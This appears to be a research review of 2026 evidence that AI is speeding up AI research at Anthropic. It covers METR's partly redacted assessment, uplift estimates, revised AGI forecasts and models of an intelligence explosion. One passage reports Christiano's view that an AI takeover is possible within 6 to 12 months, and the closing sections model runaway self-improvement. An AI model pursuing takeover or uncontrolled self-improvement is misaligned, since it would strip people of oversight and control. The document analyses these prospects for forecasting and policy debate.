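Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether they affected its conclusions. It reported that Anthropic had removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, including important intermediate measurements and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

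Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up the company's research, though it was hard to determine by how much.

The hidden evidence could make the case stronger than the public index does, and Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying this. But METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine it. Readers have to rely on METR's judgement, an arrangement METR itself did not consider ideal. METR also acknowledged that its judgement might be under pressure, because companies might deny it access in future if it criticised redactions.

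### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR had no decisive evidence, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. METR thought other factors had probably mattered a lot in late 2025.

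The interviews suggest how AI might have this effect. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more ideas. Supporters of early acceleration expect this of a half-automated lab. But another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up.

Anthropic's staff also voted in informal polls on Slack. According to Brinsa, their average answer in October was that Anthropic's best internal model sped up their own work about twelvefold. METR gave these answers little weight because people had voted with emoji and without much thought.

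The polls are consistent with a pace of 2x. As a rough rule, software progress speeds up by the square root of the labour uplift. With Greenblatt's split between software and computing power, a 12x labour uplift then gives an overall pace of 2.0x. Cotra starts from the doubled pace and infers a labour uplift of around 10x. The agreement is suggestive at best, because both the rule and the poll are very rough.

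METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers saw "signs of life". If METR is right about both the pace and its cause, partial automation has already nearly doubled the speed of progress at one company. The AGI-first picture predicts little speed-up at this stage.

Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year. That would matter to anyone who expects a shortage of experiment compute to hold research back soon. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell how thoroughly METR looked for them.

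### Reasoning models and reinforcement learning

AI progress had already sped up once before coding agents could do much. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four capability measures it examined: its general index, METR's time horizons and the mathematics index. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data and checked how well each predicted the next six months. The best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and one for other models. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast.

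Companies train these models with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching a correct answer. Around the same time, they also began using more of this training and letting models work longer on each problem. Epoch AI cannot separate the effects of these changes, but each could have happened without AI helping with the research.

After METR's report, the blogger nostalgebraist suggested in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that Anthropic had gone through the same one-time acceleration as OpenAI, but later. On this account, the industry's pace jumped in 2024 because OpenAI, whose models then dominated the frontier, sped up. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their improvement also became about twice as fast. Nobody had credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because the agents of 2024 were too weak.

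METR partly accepts this, since it thinks factors other than AI helped in late 2025. The disagreement is about why progress was still fast a year later. A supporter of METR's view could argue that growing help from AI must be sustaining the pace, because the gains from a new training method should fade as researchers use up the easier improvements. But OpenAI's faster trend also seems to have lasted, and it began without much help from agents. METR may have a better argument, but Anthropic redacted METR's reasons.

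If coding agents caused most of Anthropic's acceleration, OpenAI should have sped up a second time once it had similar agents. But nostalgebraist doesn't see the industry's frontier speeding up twice, which counts against METR's figure of 80%. However, the public scores are sparse and exclude anything OpenAI has not released.

Davidson's 2023 model made early acceleration central, but Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, attributes part of the faster progress to AI having become easier to improve, for example through reinforcement learning, rather than to more research effort.

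### Larger models, more computing power and more staff

The scores of the unreleased models that METR added kept rising quickly after Anthropic moved from its Opus models to the larger Mythos line in the spring of 2026, which doesn't fit a single jump. With public models alone, one can argue that scores jumped at Mythos and otherwise kept rising at the old rate.

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a compromise fits quite well, with a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. dprkay also noticed that two of the unreleased models have the same dates as public ones, and took them to be versions of the same underlying models. If so, the graph contains less independent evidence than the number of points suggests. But even this reading leaves a substantial acceleration after the jump.

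METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. Training compute kept growing, but steady growth had already produced the old trend, so compute could explain a break in that trend only if it had grown faster. This also limits how much of the change larger models can explain, because they generally take more compute to train.

The finding doesn't cover staff or experiment compute, which are separate from training compute. One researcher thinks hiring was the main cause of the acceleration. METR reviewed the company's headcount and still attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Without a public breakdown, outsiders can't tell how much hiring contributed.

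### Tuning to the tests

Training models on problems similar to those in a benchmark can raise their scores more than it improves their other work. METR listed this as one reason its estimate could be too high, along with Anthropic's relatively slow progress before late 2025.

Epoch AI's results give some reason to suspect that the acceleration is strongest where companies aim their training. Three of its four measures showed acceleration. The exception was an index built from WeirdML, a benchmark that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Companies had not concentrated their recent training on tasks like this. However, Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it may have missed an acceleration.

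The remaining acceleration attributable to AI depends on the estimate used. The table applies METR's guess of 80% to each estimate's increase above 1x.

| Estimate | Pace | Pace with AI's contribution alone |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest of METR's alternative analyses | 1.1x | 1.1x |
| All developers' models included | 1.4x | 1.3x |
| dprkay's jump plus a steeper slope | 1.6x | 1.5x |
| METR's main analysis | 1.9x | 1.7x |
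| METR's overall judgement | 2x | 1.8x |
| Highest of METR's alternative analyses | 2.9x | 2.5x |

The 80% is a guess and might not hold for every row. If the late arrival of reinforcement learning explains most of the change, the last column could be close to 1x throughout. By METR's central figures, AI's contribution alone is slightly less than a doubling. Anthropic's threshold may still be met, because it requires only that the doubling be plausibly attributable to AI.

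### Counting discoveries

The rate of discoveries offers a check on acceleration that doesn't depend on benchmark scores. Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had increased that rate. Their study, *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?*, appeared in METR's *Notes* in August 2026.

Tuning a model to a benchmark cannot produce a new theorem or a faster algorithm, so a rise in the number of such discoveries would be good evidence that AI's abilities carry over to real research. It would be weaker evidence about the pace of AI progress, because the number also rises when more people search or when AI works through easy problems that nobody had bothered with. Most theorems and security flaws also don't help anyone build better AI. Algorithms are the closest of the three fields to AI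 R&D, but companies keep many of their best ones secret.

In an April note, METR came closer to AI research by studying the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR separated the improvements made by people from those made by AI agents. The contest has a clear measure of progress and a public history, which a company's internal research usually lacks. But it is tiny compared with training a frontier model, so it can't show whether agents help as much when each experiment needs thousands of chips.

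### Work without a clear answer

METR's estimate for Anthropic covers tasks that people can specify precisely and computers can often grade. Reinforcement learning works best on these tasks because training needs a quick and reliable signal of success. Researchers choosing a research direction get no such signal for months, and sometimes never get a clear one. AI could therefore improve twice as fast at writing experiments but much more slowly at deciding whether they are worth running.

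Later in November, METR published new tests that covered both kinds of work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Models were also improving on tasks that are hard to score, but from a lower level. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

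Designing evaluations is part of AI R&D, so the failure is relevant to full automation. It matters less for partial automation, because a researcher who thinks of a good evaluation can still have AI build and run it in an afternoon.

Even in coding, benchmarks can overstate how much AI helps. In March, METR asked maintainers of software projects whether they would accept code that recent AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a common programming test. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the automatic tests. If people have to repair or reject that much code, a company gains less than the scores suggest, though the gain is still substantial.

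Data from inside OpenAI and Google show a similar gap. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of real tasks that AI completes at the two companies with the length expected from benchmark scores. At 80% reliability, the expected length was 33 times the actual length at OpenAI and 41 times at Google. The lengths in the original *AI 2027* scenario were more than 100 times the actual lengths at both companies. Naam also found that the length of tasks AI could do at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than either the scenario or the benchmark trend implied.

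A constant 33-fold gap between performance on benchmarks and on real tasks would only delay the trend by about five doublings, or a year and a half at METR's latest rate. If performance on real tasks is also improving more slowly, as Naam reports, the gap will keep widening and full automation could be much further away than benchmarks suggest.

Neither possibility rules out an acceleration now. People at an AI company can divide a long project into short tasks, give many of them to AI and do the rest themselves. The researcher who told METR about the skipped experiments needed AI to do only a day or two of coding.

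## November 2026: forecasts revised after the measurements

If Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed, its researchers must be working far more than twice as fast, because their labour is only one of the inputs to progress. Within a week of METR's assessment, forecasters were using this inference to move their forecast dates earlier. Even those who had modelled AI speeding up research well before AGI had expected much less acceleration by the end of 2026. Sceptics answered that Anthropic might also have given its researchers more chips, and that faster research would not necessarily keep accelerating.

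### From a doubled pace to a tenfold labour uplift

Cotra works backwards from METR's estimate in three steps:

1. Training compute kept growing at its old rate, so software must have supplied the whole acceleration. Software gains must therefore be coming perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. Cotra widens this to 2–3x, because both the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.
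2. Software gains require research labour and experiment compute. If the two matter equally and experiment compute has stayed on its old trend, the labour uplift has to be the square of the software speed-up, or about 4x to 9x.
3. Because faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, AI's help must keep growing just to hold the new pace. After several months of this, the uplift may need to be around 10x.

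The first step depends on the share of past progress that came from software. If that share is s and overall progress is now p times its past rate, software must be improving 1 + (p − 1)/s times as fast as before. If the overall pace has doubled, that is 3x when s is one-half and 2.5x when s is two-thirds.

Cotra uses "10x uplift" to mean that each researcher gets ten days of work done for every day that passes outside the company. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve much less, and she doubts that any amount of hiring could have sped Anthropic up this much.

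The second step is the most fragile. It assumes that

software speed-up = (labour uplift)^a × (experiment compute relative to trend)^(1 − a)

with a equal to one-half. The table starts from the upper end of Cotra's range, where software supplied half of past progress, and changes one assumption at a time. It leaves out her third step, which would raise every figure.

| Change to the assumptions | Software speed-up | Labour uplift needed |
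|---|---|---|
| None | 3x | 9x |
| Software supplied two-thirds of past progress | 2.5x | 6.3x |
| AI caused only 80% of the acceleration | 2.6x | 6.8x |
| The pace rose to 1.4x instead of 2x | 1.8x | 3.2x |
| Labour matters slightly more than compute (a = 0.55) | 3x | 7.4x |
| Labour matters much less than compute (a = 0.3) | 3x | 39x |
| Experiment compute is at twice its trend | 3x | 4.5x |
| Experiment compute has grown in step with labour | 3x | 3x |

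An answer as high as 39x would be reason to doubt that AI caused the acceleration at all. The last two rows matter most because METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in experiment compute.

### Chips for experiments

Karthik Tadepalli, a researcher at the policy institute GovAI, first wrote an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings, then grew less comfortable with them. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that experiment compute has almost certainly grown faster than its trend. A company whose researchers suddenly get more done has a strong reason to give them more chips, since otherwise their extra ideas would have to wait to be tested. In Greenblatt's model, which uses the 0.55 in the table, doubling experiment compute relative to its trend raises the overall pace to 1.24x without any help from AI.

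A week later, Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, concluded that if R&D compute grew in proportion to AI's help, AI would account for less than half of the acceleration. As a rough illustration, if software supplied two-thirds of past progress, doubling the overall pace would require a 2.5x software speed-up. Increasing both labour and experiment compute 2.5-fold would be enough, but the extra labour alone would raise the overall pace to only 1.44x, which is 44% of the increase.

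Nobody outside Anthropic can check this, because the company has not published how much compute its experiments use. The split between causes also depends partly on how they are counted. If Anthropic bought or moved chips because AI had made its researchers more productive, the effect of those chips could also be credited to AI. The split still matters for forecasts, because a company can move chips into experiments only until it runs short of chips for everything else. A speed-up from this source should therefore fade sooner than one that grows with each new model.

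Tadepalli also finds the implied uplift hard to believe. His own explainer had used a labour uplift of 7x, which in Greenblatt's model raises the pace to about 1.6x. On the same assumptions, a company with a 7x uplift would rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experiment compute, than its best AI. The 98% figure follows because making researchers seven times as fast is as useful as having 49 times as many of them. He suspects that Anthropic's researchers would rather lose the AI in both cases.

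When OpenAI asked its researchers a question of this kind, the median answer was that they would give up 30% of their team's compute, or 40% of its staff, to use the best AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that either answer implies a labour uplift of about 1.3x, which would raise the overall pace to only 1.10–1.12x. He expects the true figures to be somewhat higher.

The two answers agree well, and people probably exaggerate less when asked about trade-offs than about multiples. But the researchers were comparing the best AI with GPT-5.2, an older model that already helped them, so the 1.3x excludes the uplift from GPT-5.2 itself. They also work at a different company from Anthropic. The survey is good evidence against taking a 12x self-report literally, but much weaker evidence that Anthropic's total uplift is close to 1.3x.

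METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small pilot that did not rely on self-reports. Participants had eight hours of their own active time to make a training script run faster. METR randomly gave them one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8x.

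This again compares two AI models, so the uplift over working without AI must be larger if Opus 4.6 helped at all. A gain of 1.8x between models released within the same year suggests that AI's help with such work is growing quickly, as Cotra's third step requires. But this is only one task, which a computer can score, and researchers also do a good deal of other work.

Google's recovery also counts against the idea that AI's help now decides which company leads. Tadepalli notes that Google's Gemini models had fallen behind by mid-2026 and then caught up on public benchmarks, even though Google's own figures for research automation are closer to OpenAI's than to METR's account of Anthropic. If better internal models gave a compounding advantage, Google should have fallen further behind. He concedes that Google may still trail in unreleased models. The comparison is also weak evidence if AI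 speeds up all three companies by similar amounts.

### Three forecasts from the AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, revised its forecasts three times in 2026. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder about a year and a half earlier, to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount, to mid-2030. Time horizons had grown faster than they expected. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, at 80% reliability, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

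In August the group added a method that relies on coding uplift, the statistic Kokotajlo had wanted. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, assume that the uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put the present uplift at 2x, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20x. The quantity that doubles must therefore rise from 1 to 19:

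log₂(19) × 5 months ≈ 21 months

This gives May 2028. The date depends less on the present uplift than one might expect. An uplift of 4x, the average in an Anthropic staff survey from April, would bring it forward to autumn 2027, and 1.3x would delay it to early 2029. After weighing this method against two others, Kokotajlo had a median of November 2027, Halstead January 2029 and Lifland January 2030. They described these revisions as small.

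The August assumptions also show why METR's result surprised them. An uplift of 2x in August, with a five-month doubling time, becomes 2.5x by November. Cotra's method would convert that to an overall pace of about 1.3x, even if all research labour sped up as much as coding.

On 10 November, five days after METR's assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone had raised the pace of AI progress to 1.7x. Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive of the August forecasts, had given a less than 4% chance of reaching that level by November. The 1.7x estimate put AI-driven acceleration about five months ahead of the original *AI 2027* scenario, whose early speed-ups the group had judged too large in December 2025.

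In the November update, all the forecasters now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development much. In August, even Kokotajlo had given only a 50% chance of that before 2029, and Lifland's median forecast for an Automated Coder, an easier target, had been January 2030. They also give a chance of between 35% and 65% that AI will match or beat top human experts at virtually every cognitive task before 2028. They call this Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is a stricter version of AGI.

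Their methods give dates more than a year apart:

| Method | Median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Existing model, keeping only simulations that match a 1.7x pace in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Trend in research taste at the recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in AI's help for each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in how much of its research Anthropic has automated | late 2027 |
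| Trend in labour uplift, as staff report it | mid-2028 |

The forecasts in the second row and the last two rows assume no further acceleration from automation. Dates in 2027 therefore don't depend entirely on a feedback loop, since continuing at the new pace would produce most of the progress they require. All the methods rely heavily on data from one company, which is a weakness.

The February 2027 forecast deserves the least weight. The forecasters discarded more than 96% of the simulations, even in the version most favourable to fast progress, and took the date from the rest. In most of the remaining simulations, the pace was already rising steeply in November. The date moved later when the forecasters also required a pace of 1.2x in May, because a rise from 1.2x to 1.7x is less steep than the rise in a typical remaining simulation.

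The low probability that the model gave this result also affects how far to trust the measurement. Suppose 4% was a fair starting point, and METR's findings were ten times as likely if AI had raised the pace to 1.7x as if it hadn't. The probability that AI had done so would rise to only 29%. Lifland and colleagues took the surprise mainly as a sign that their model was wrong, which is reasonable given how often they had revised it. They looked for the error but could not reach a firm conclusion about it.

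### An earlier date and a stronger feedback loop

Most reactions to METR's assessment were about dates. Davidson separates two conclusions that people tended to treat as one. The first is that AI will fully automate AI research sooner. The second is that progress will keep accelerating after that, even without more hardware. He updated strongly towards the first and moderately towards the second.

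The case for an earlier date is that AI already speeds up research more than he had realised, so full automation is closer, and that models are improving faster, so the remaining progress will take less time.

For the second conclusion, he divides the feedback loop into three stages and asks what the evidence adds to each.

- **Better AI supplies more research labour.** Capabilities rose by about two years' worth of former progress in a year, and research labour appears to have grown far more than he would have expected from that. He now considers this stage much stronger than he used to.
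- **More labour produces more research effort.** Progress doubled although training compute grew no faster than before. This counts against the extreme view that extra labour barely helps unless compute accelerates with it. It doesn't test the moderate view, which Davidson finds more plausible, that a shortage of compute will eventually cap the pace at several times today's. He considers this stage only slightly stronger.
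- **More effort produces better AI.** Some of the acceleration seems to have come from AI becoming easier to improve. He considers this stage a bit stronger.

To combine the stages in a rough calculation, suppose a 1% improvement in software raises research labour by x%, a 1% rise in labour raises effective research effort by y%, and r is again the returns to software research. Progress then accelerates if x × y × r is greater than 1. With x at 1 and r at 1.2, the product is 1.08 when y is 0.9 but only 0.6 when y is 0.5. A modest disagreement about compute can therefore lead people who agree about everything else to opposite conclusions about whether there will be an explosion.

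Davidson adds that someone who doubts AI caused the acceleration still has to explain it. If labour did not grow much, the same effort must have produced more progress than before, which strengthens the third stage. The exception is if other inputs, such as staff or experiment compute, grew faster. Tadepalli's argument relies on this exception, so the missing figures for experiment compute affect both the case for an explosion and the date of full automation.

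Davidson thinks the evidence favours accelerating progress but "could still go either way". Even without continued acceleration, he expects automated research to make progress much faster than it is now.

### Christiano and Patel

Christiano had argued since 2018 that AI progress would be continuous, with weaker systems speeding up research before stronger ones arrived. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Christiano now expects very rapid progress very soon, with a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. He wants companies to pause until alignment and security are in much better shape. The new forecast fits his earlier position, because a continuous take-off can still be fast.

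Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat less than 50%. He thinks some people overreacted to METR's findings after failing to react to months of similar statements from Anthropic and OpenAI.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind over roughly three months. Earlier in the year, he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI that matches the best human experts in every field by 2030, and considers it plausible in 2027. He cites METR's findings, Anthropic's figures and the rising use of coding agents at OpenAI. Among OpenAI's researchers, the top tenth by usage went from using about $1,000 worth a day at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 by the end of August. That shows how much they value additional use of the agents, though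 spending is an input and could rise faster than the research it buys.

Patel's main argument comes from mathematics. In 2023 language models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and by the autumn of 2026 one had solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. The philosopher Toby Ord had objected that AI was automating proofs without showing much ability to ask powerful questions or find new fields. Patel accepts this but argues that it matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want understanding, which solved problems only partly provide, while AI companies want whatever makes a model better, even if no theory explains it. Persistent search through combinations of known ideas should therefore be worth more in AI research than in mathematics.

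He gives the Transformer as an example. Researchers already knew about attention, its central component, before the 2017 paper, and a friend of his at an AI company argues that somebody could have invented the whole design two years earlier.

The argument makes it less likely that AI needs deep originality before it can greatly speed up research. It accounts less well for the resources needed to test ideas. Checking a proof takes very little compute, whereas testing a training method takes much more, and a result at small scale may not hold at large scale. It is also hard to see in hindsight how many other combinations looked as promising in 2015 as the Transformer's. In Forethought's interviews, most of the AI researchers said the main limit on acceleration was the time experiments take to run, and one said there was already a backlog of experiments.

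### Naam's weak loop

Ramez Naam, a technology forecaster and novelist, argued against an intelligence explosion in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026), published about six weeks before METR's assessment. He agrees that AI already helps to improve itself, but estimates that this loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. That would put the product above at 0.1 to 0.2.

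Naam's reasoning starts from diminishing returns. Companies have had to multiply their resources to keep progress steady, and they may need better AI just to maintain that pace. A company could then hand over more and more research to AI without visibly speeding up. Naam still expects very fast progress compared with almost any other technology. He says that he could be wrong, because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and that better data are needed.

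Naam had seen no signs of runaway acceleration. METR soon supplied evidence that the pace at Anthropic had doubled, which is acceleration but not necessarily runaway. Chips and staff were growing throughout, so the doubling is compatible with a feedback loop that can't sustain itself. But if METR is right that AI caused most of the change, the first stage of the loop is probably stronger than it looked in September. Naam drew heavily on data from OpenAI, and in November called it irresponsible of Anthropic to withhold evidence of the same quality.

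Chan and colleagues reach a milder version of his conclusion about the present. They write that the gains from automation have not yet reached the level that would trigger an explosion, but that newer systems are probably approaching it. They cite *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a July 2026 paper by Tom Cunningham and others.

### Weak links and the two conditions for an explosion

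Economists usually model research as if enough weak researchers could replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli instead models research as a chain of different tasks in which the weakest link holds back the rest.

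AI can then improve in capability, which is the share of research tasks it can do at all, and in efficiency, which is how much work each chip does on those tasks. The table shows research capacity as a multiple of what the human researchers could do alone, calculated with his formula and his estimate of how easily one task can substitute for another.

| AI labour, relative to human researchers | AI can do 50% of tasks | AI can do 90% | AI can do 99% |
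|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 4.3x | 11x | 11x |
| 100 times | 5.5x | 68x | 101x |
| Unlimited | 5.9x | about 370x | about 130,000x |

In the first column, a lab that can automate half its tasks gains little however cheap AI becomes. In the first row, a lab with a limited supply of AI labour gains nothing from automating more than 90% of its tasks, because it has to spread the same labour over more of them. An explosion requires both the share of tasks AI can do and the supply of cheap AI labour to keep growing.

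In the model, A is the level of AI technology. A 1% rise in A increases efficiency by η% and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ%. As before, λ is below 1 when researchers duplicate each other's work, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The number σ, between 0 and 1, is higher when tasks can more easily make up for each other. With chips and staff held fixed, progress keeps accelerating only if two ratios are both above 1:

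efficiency: λη / β > 1

capability: λμ / ((1 − σ)β) > 1

For growth to keep speeding up, each doubling of all the research ever done must more than double both the labour that the chips supply and the ceiling that the remaining human tasks impose. If either consistently falls short of doubling, growth eventually slows.

Tadepalli estimates 1.07 for efficiency (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for capability (0.60 to 8.22). Both conditions hold in 49% of his simulations, and efficiency is the lower of the two in 80%. Published estimates of how fast efficiency improves differ by a factor of ten. An explosion happens in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

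In this model, an explosion can happen even though the share of research tasks done by humans shrinks but never reaches zero. If that is right, the AGI-first picture is wrong to treat full automation as the threshold, and whether an explosion happens depends on how fast the human share shrinks compared with how fast ideas get harder to find.

The 2026 measurements are mainly about the capability condition. Test scores and time horizons, which track what AI can do, have been rising faster. If AI improves more slowly on real research tasks than on benchmarks, as Naam's data suggest, 3.45 is too high, though a lower figure could still meet the condition. The efficiency condition is more likely to fail, and there is much less evidence about it. METR's estimates of algorithmic progress at Anthropic might have helped, but the company redacted them.

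### Compute, hardware and the time between generations

Tadepalli's model covers the chips that run AI researchers and leaves out the chips that run their experiments. Chan and colleagues summarise an analysis by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu of what those experiments require. If experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data available imply that software alone can't produce an explosion. More efficient algorithms don't remove this obstacle, because they reduce the compute needed for training runs and for experiments by the same factor. If researchers can learn enough from small experiments, the obstacle largely disappears.

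Anthropic's record cannot settle which is true, because its hardware grew throughout the period METR studied, and a software intelligence explosion would have to happen without extra hardware. Anthropic's researchers may have done well because the added hardware let them test more ideas at larger scale.

Hardware could also be part of the loop. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a July 2026 paper by Davidson, Basil Halperin and others, models AI that speeds up research on both chips and software. According to Chan and colleagues, the paper found that fast enough automation of both can in principle cause explosive growth even while some tasks remain hard to automate. However, designing and building chips takes years, and METR's findings cover only one software company over one year.

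Chan and colleagues calculate that, after full automation, the pace of software progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half if the returns to research stayed at their historical level and nothing else slowed progress. They start with software doubling every 4.5 months and assume each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. The 76% comes from averaging three areas of AI research, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. A λ above 1 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace, which would be surprising. If λ is lowered to 1 and the ratio of λ to β stays the same, the tenfold rise would take nearly two years.

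Most of these models treat improvement as continuous, but Ord notes that an AI has to exist before it can help build its successor, so the time between generations can't be zero. If every generation takes three months, there are only four in a year. Each may bring a larger improvement than the one before, but capability stays finite at every date. Capability can approach infinity at a particular date only if the generation time falls rapidly towards zero.

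He also shows that growth can be faster than exponential without ever reaching such a point. If the rate of improvement is proportional to A × log(A), then A grows as the exponential of an exponential, which is extremely fast but always finite. Ord expects any such period to end once companies can't shorten the generation time further. Training runs can now take three months or more, though companies can also keep improving a model after its main training run. Lifland and colleagues had already added training time to their model in August, which made the fastest take-offs less likely. Faster progress per year, as METR measured it, could come from shorter generations or from larger improvements in each one, and Ord's condition concerns only shorter generations.

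### From AI research to everything else

The TED-AI forecasts require one more step, because a Superhuman AI Researcher could still be bad at other work. Lifland and colleagues expect automated researchers to close that gap quickly. Tadepalli replies that this is what people with later forecasts dispute, and that METR's assessment contains no evidence about it.

An AI that works on AI can change some code, run a test and learn from the result within hours. Chan and colleagues point out that feedback in fields such as biology can be slower, noisier and more expensive. Automated researchers might find ways to learn from much less feedback. If they can't, a company could run its AI research many times faster and still wait years for the data that AGI needs.
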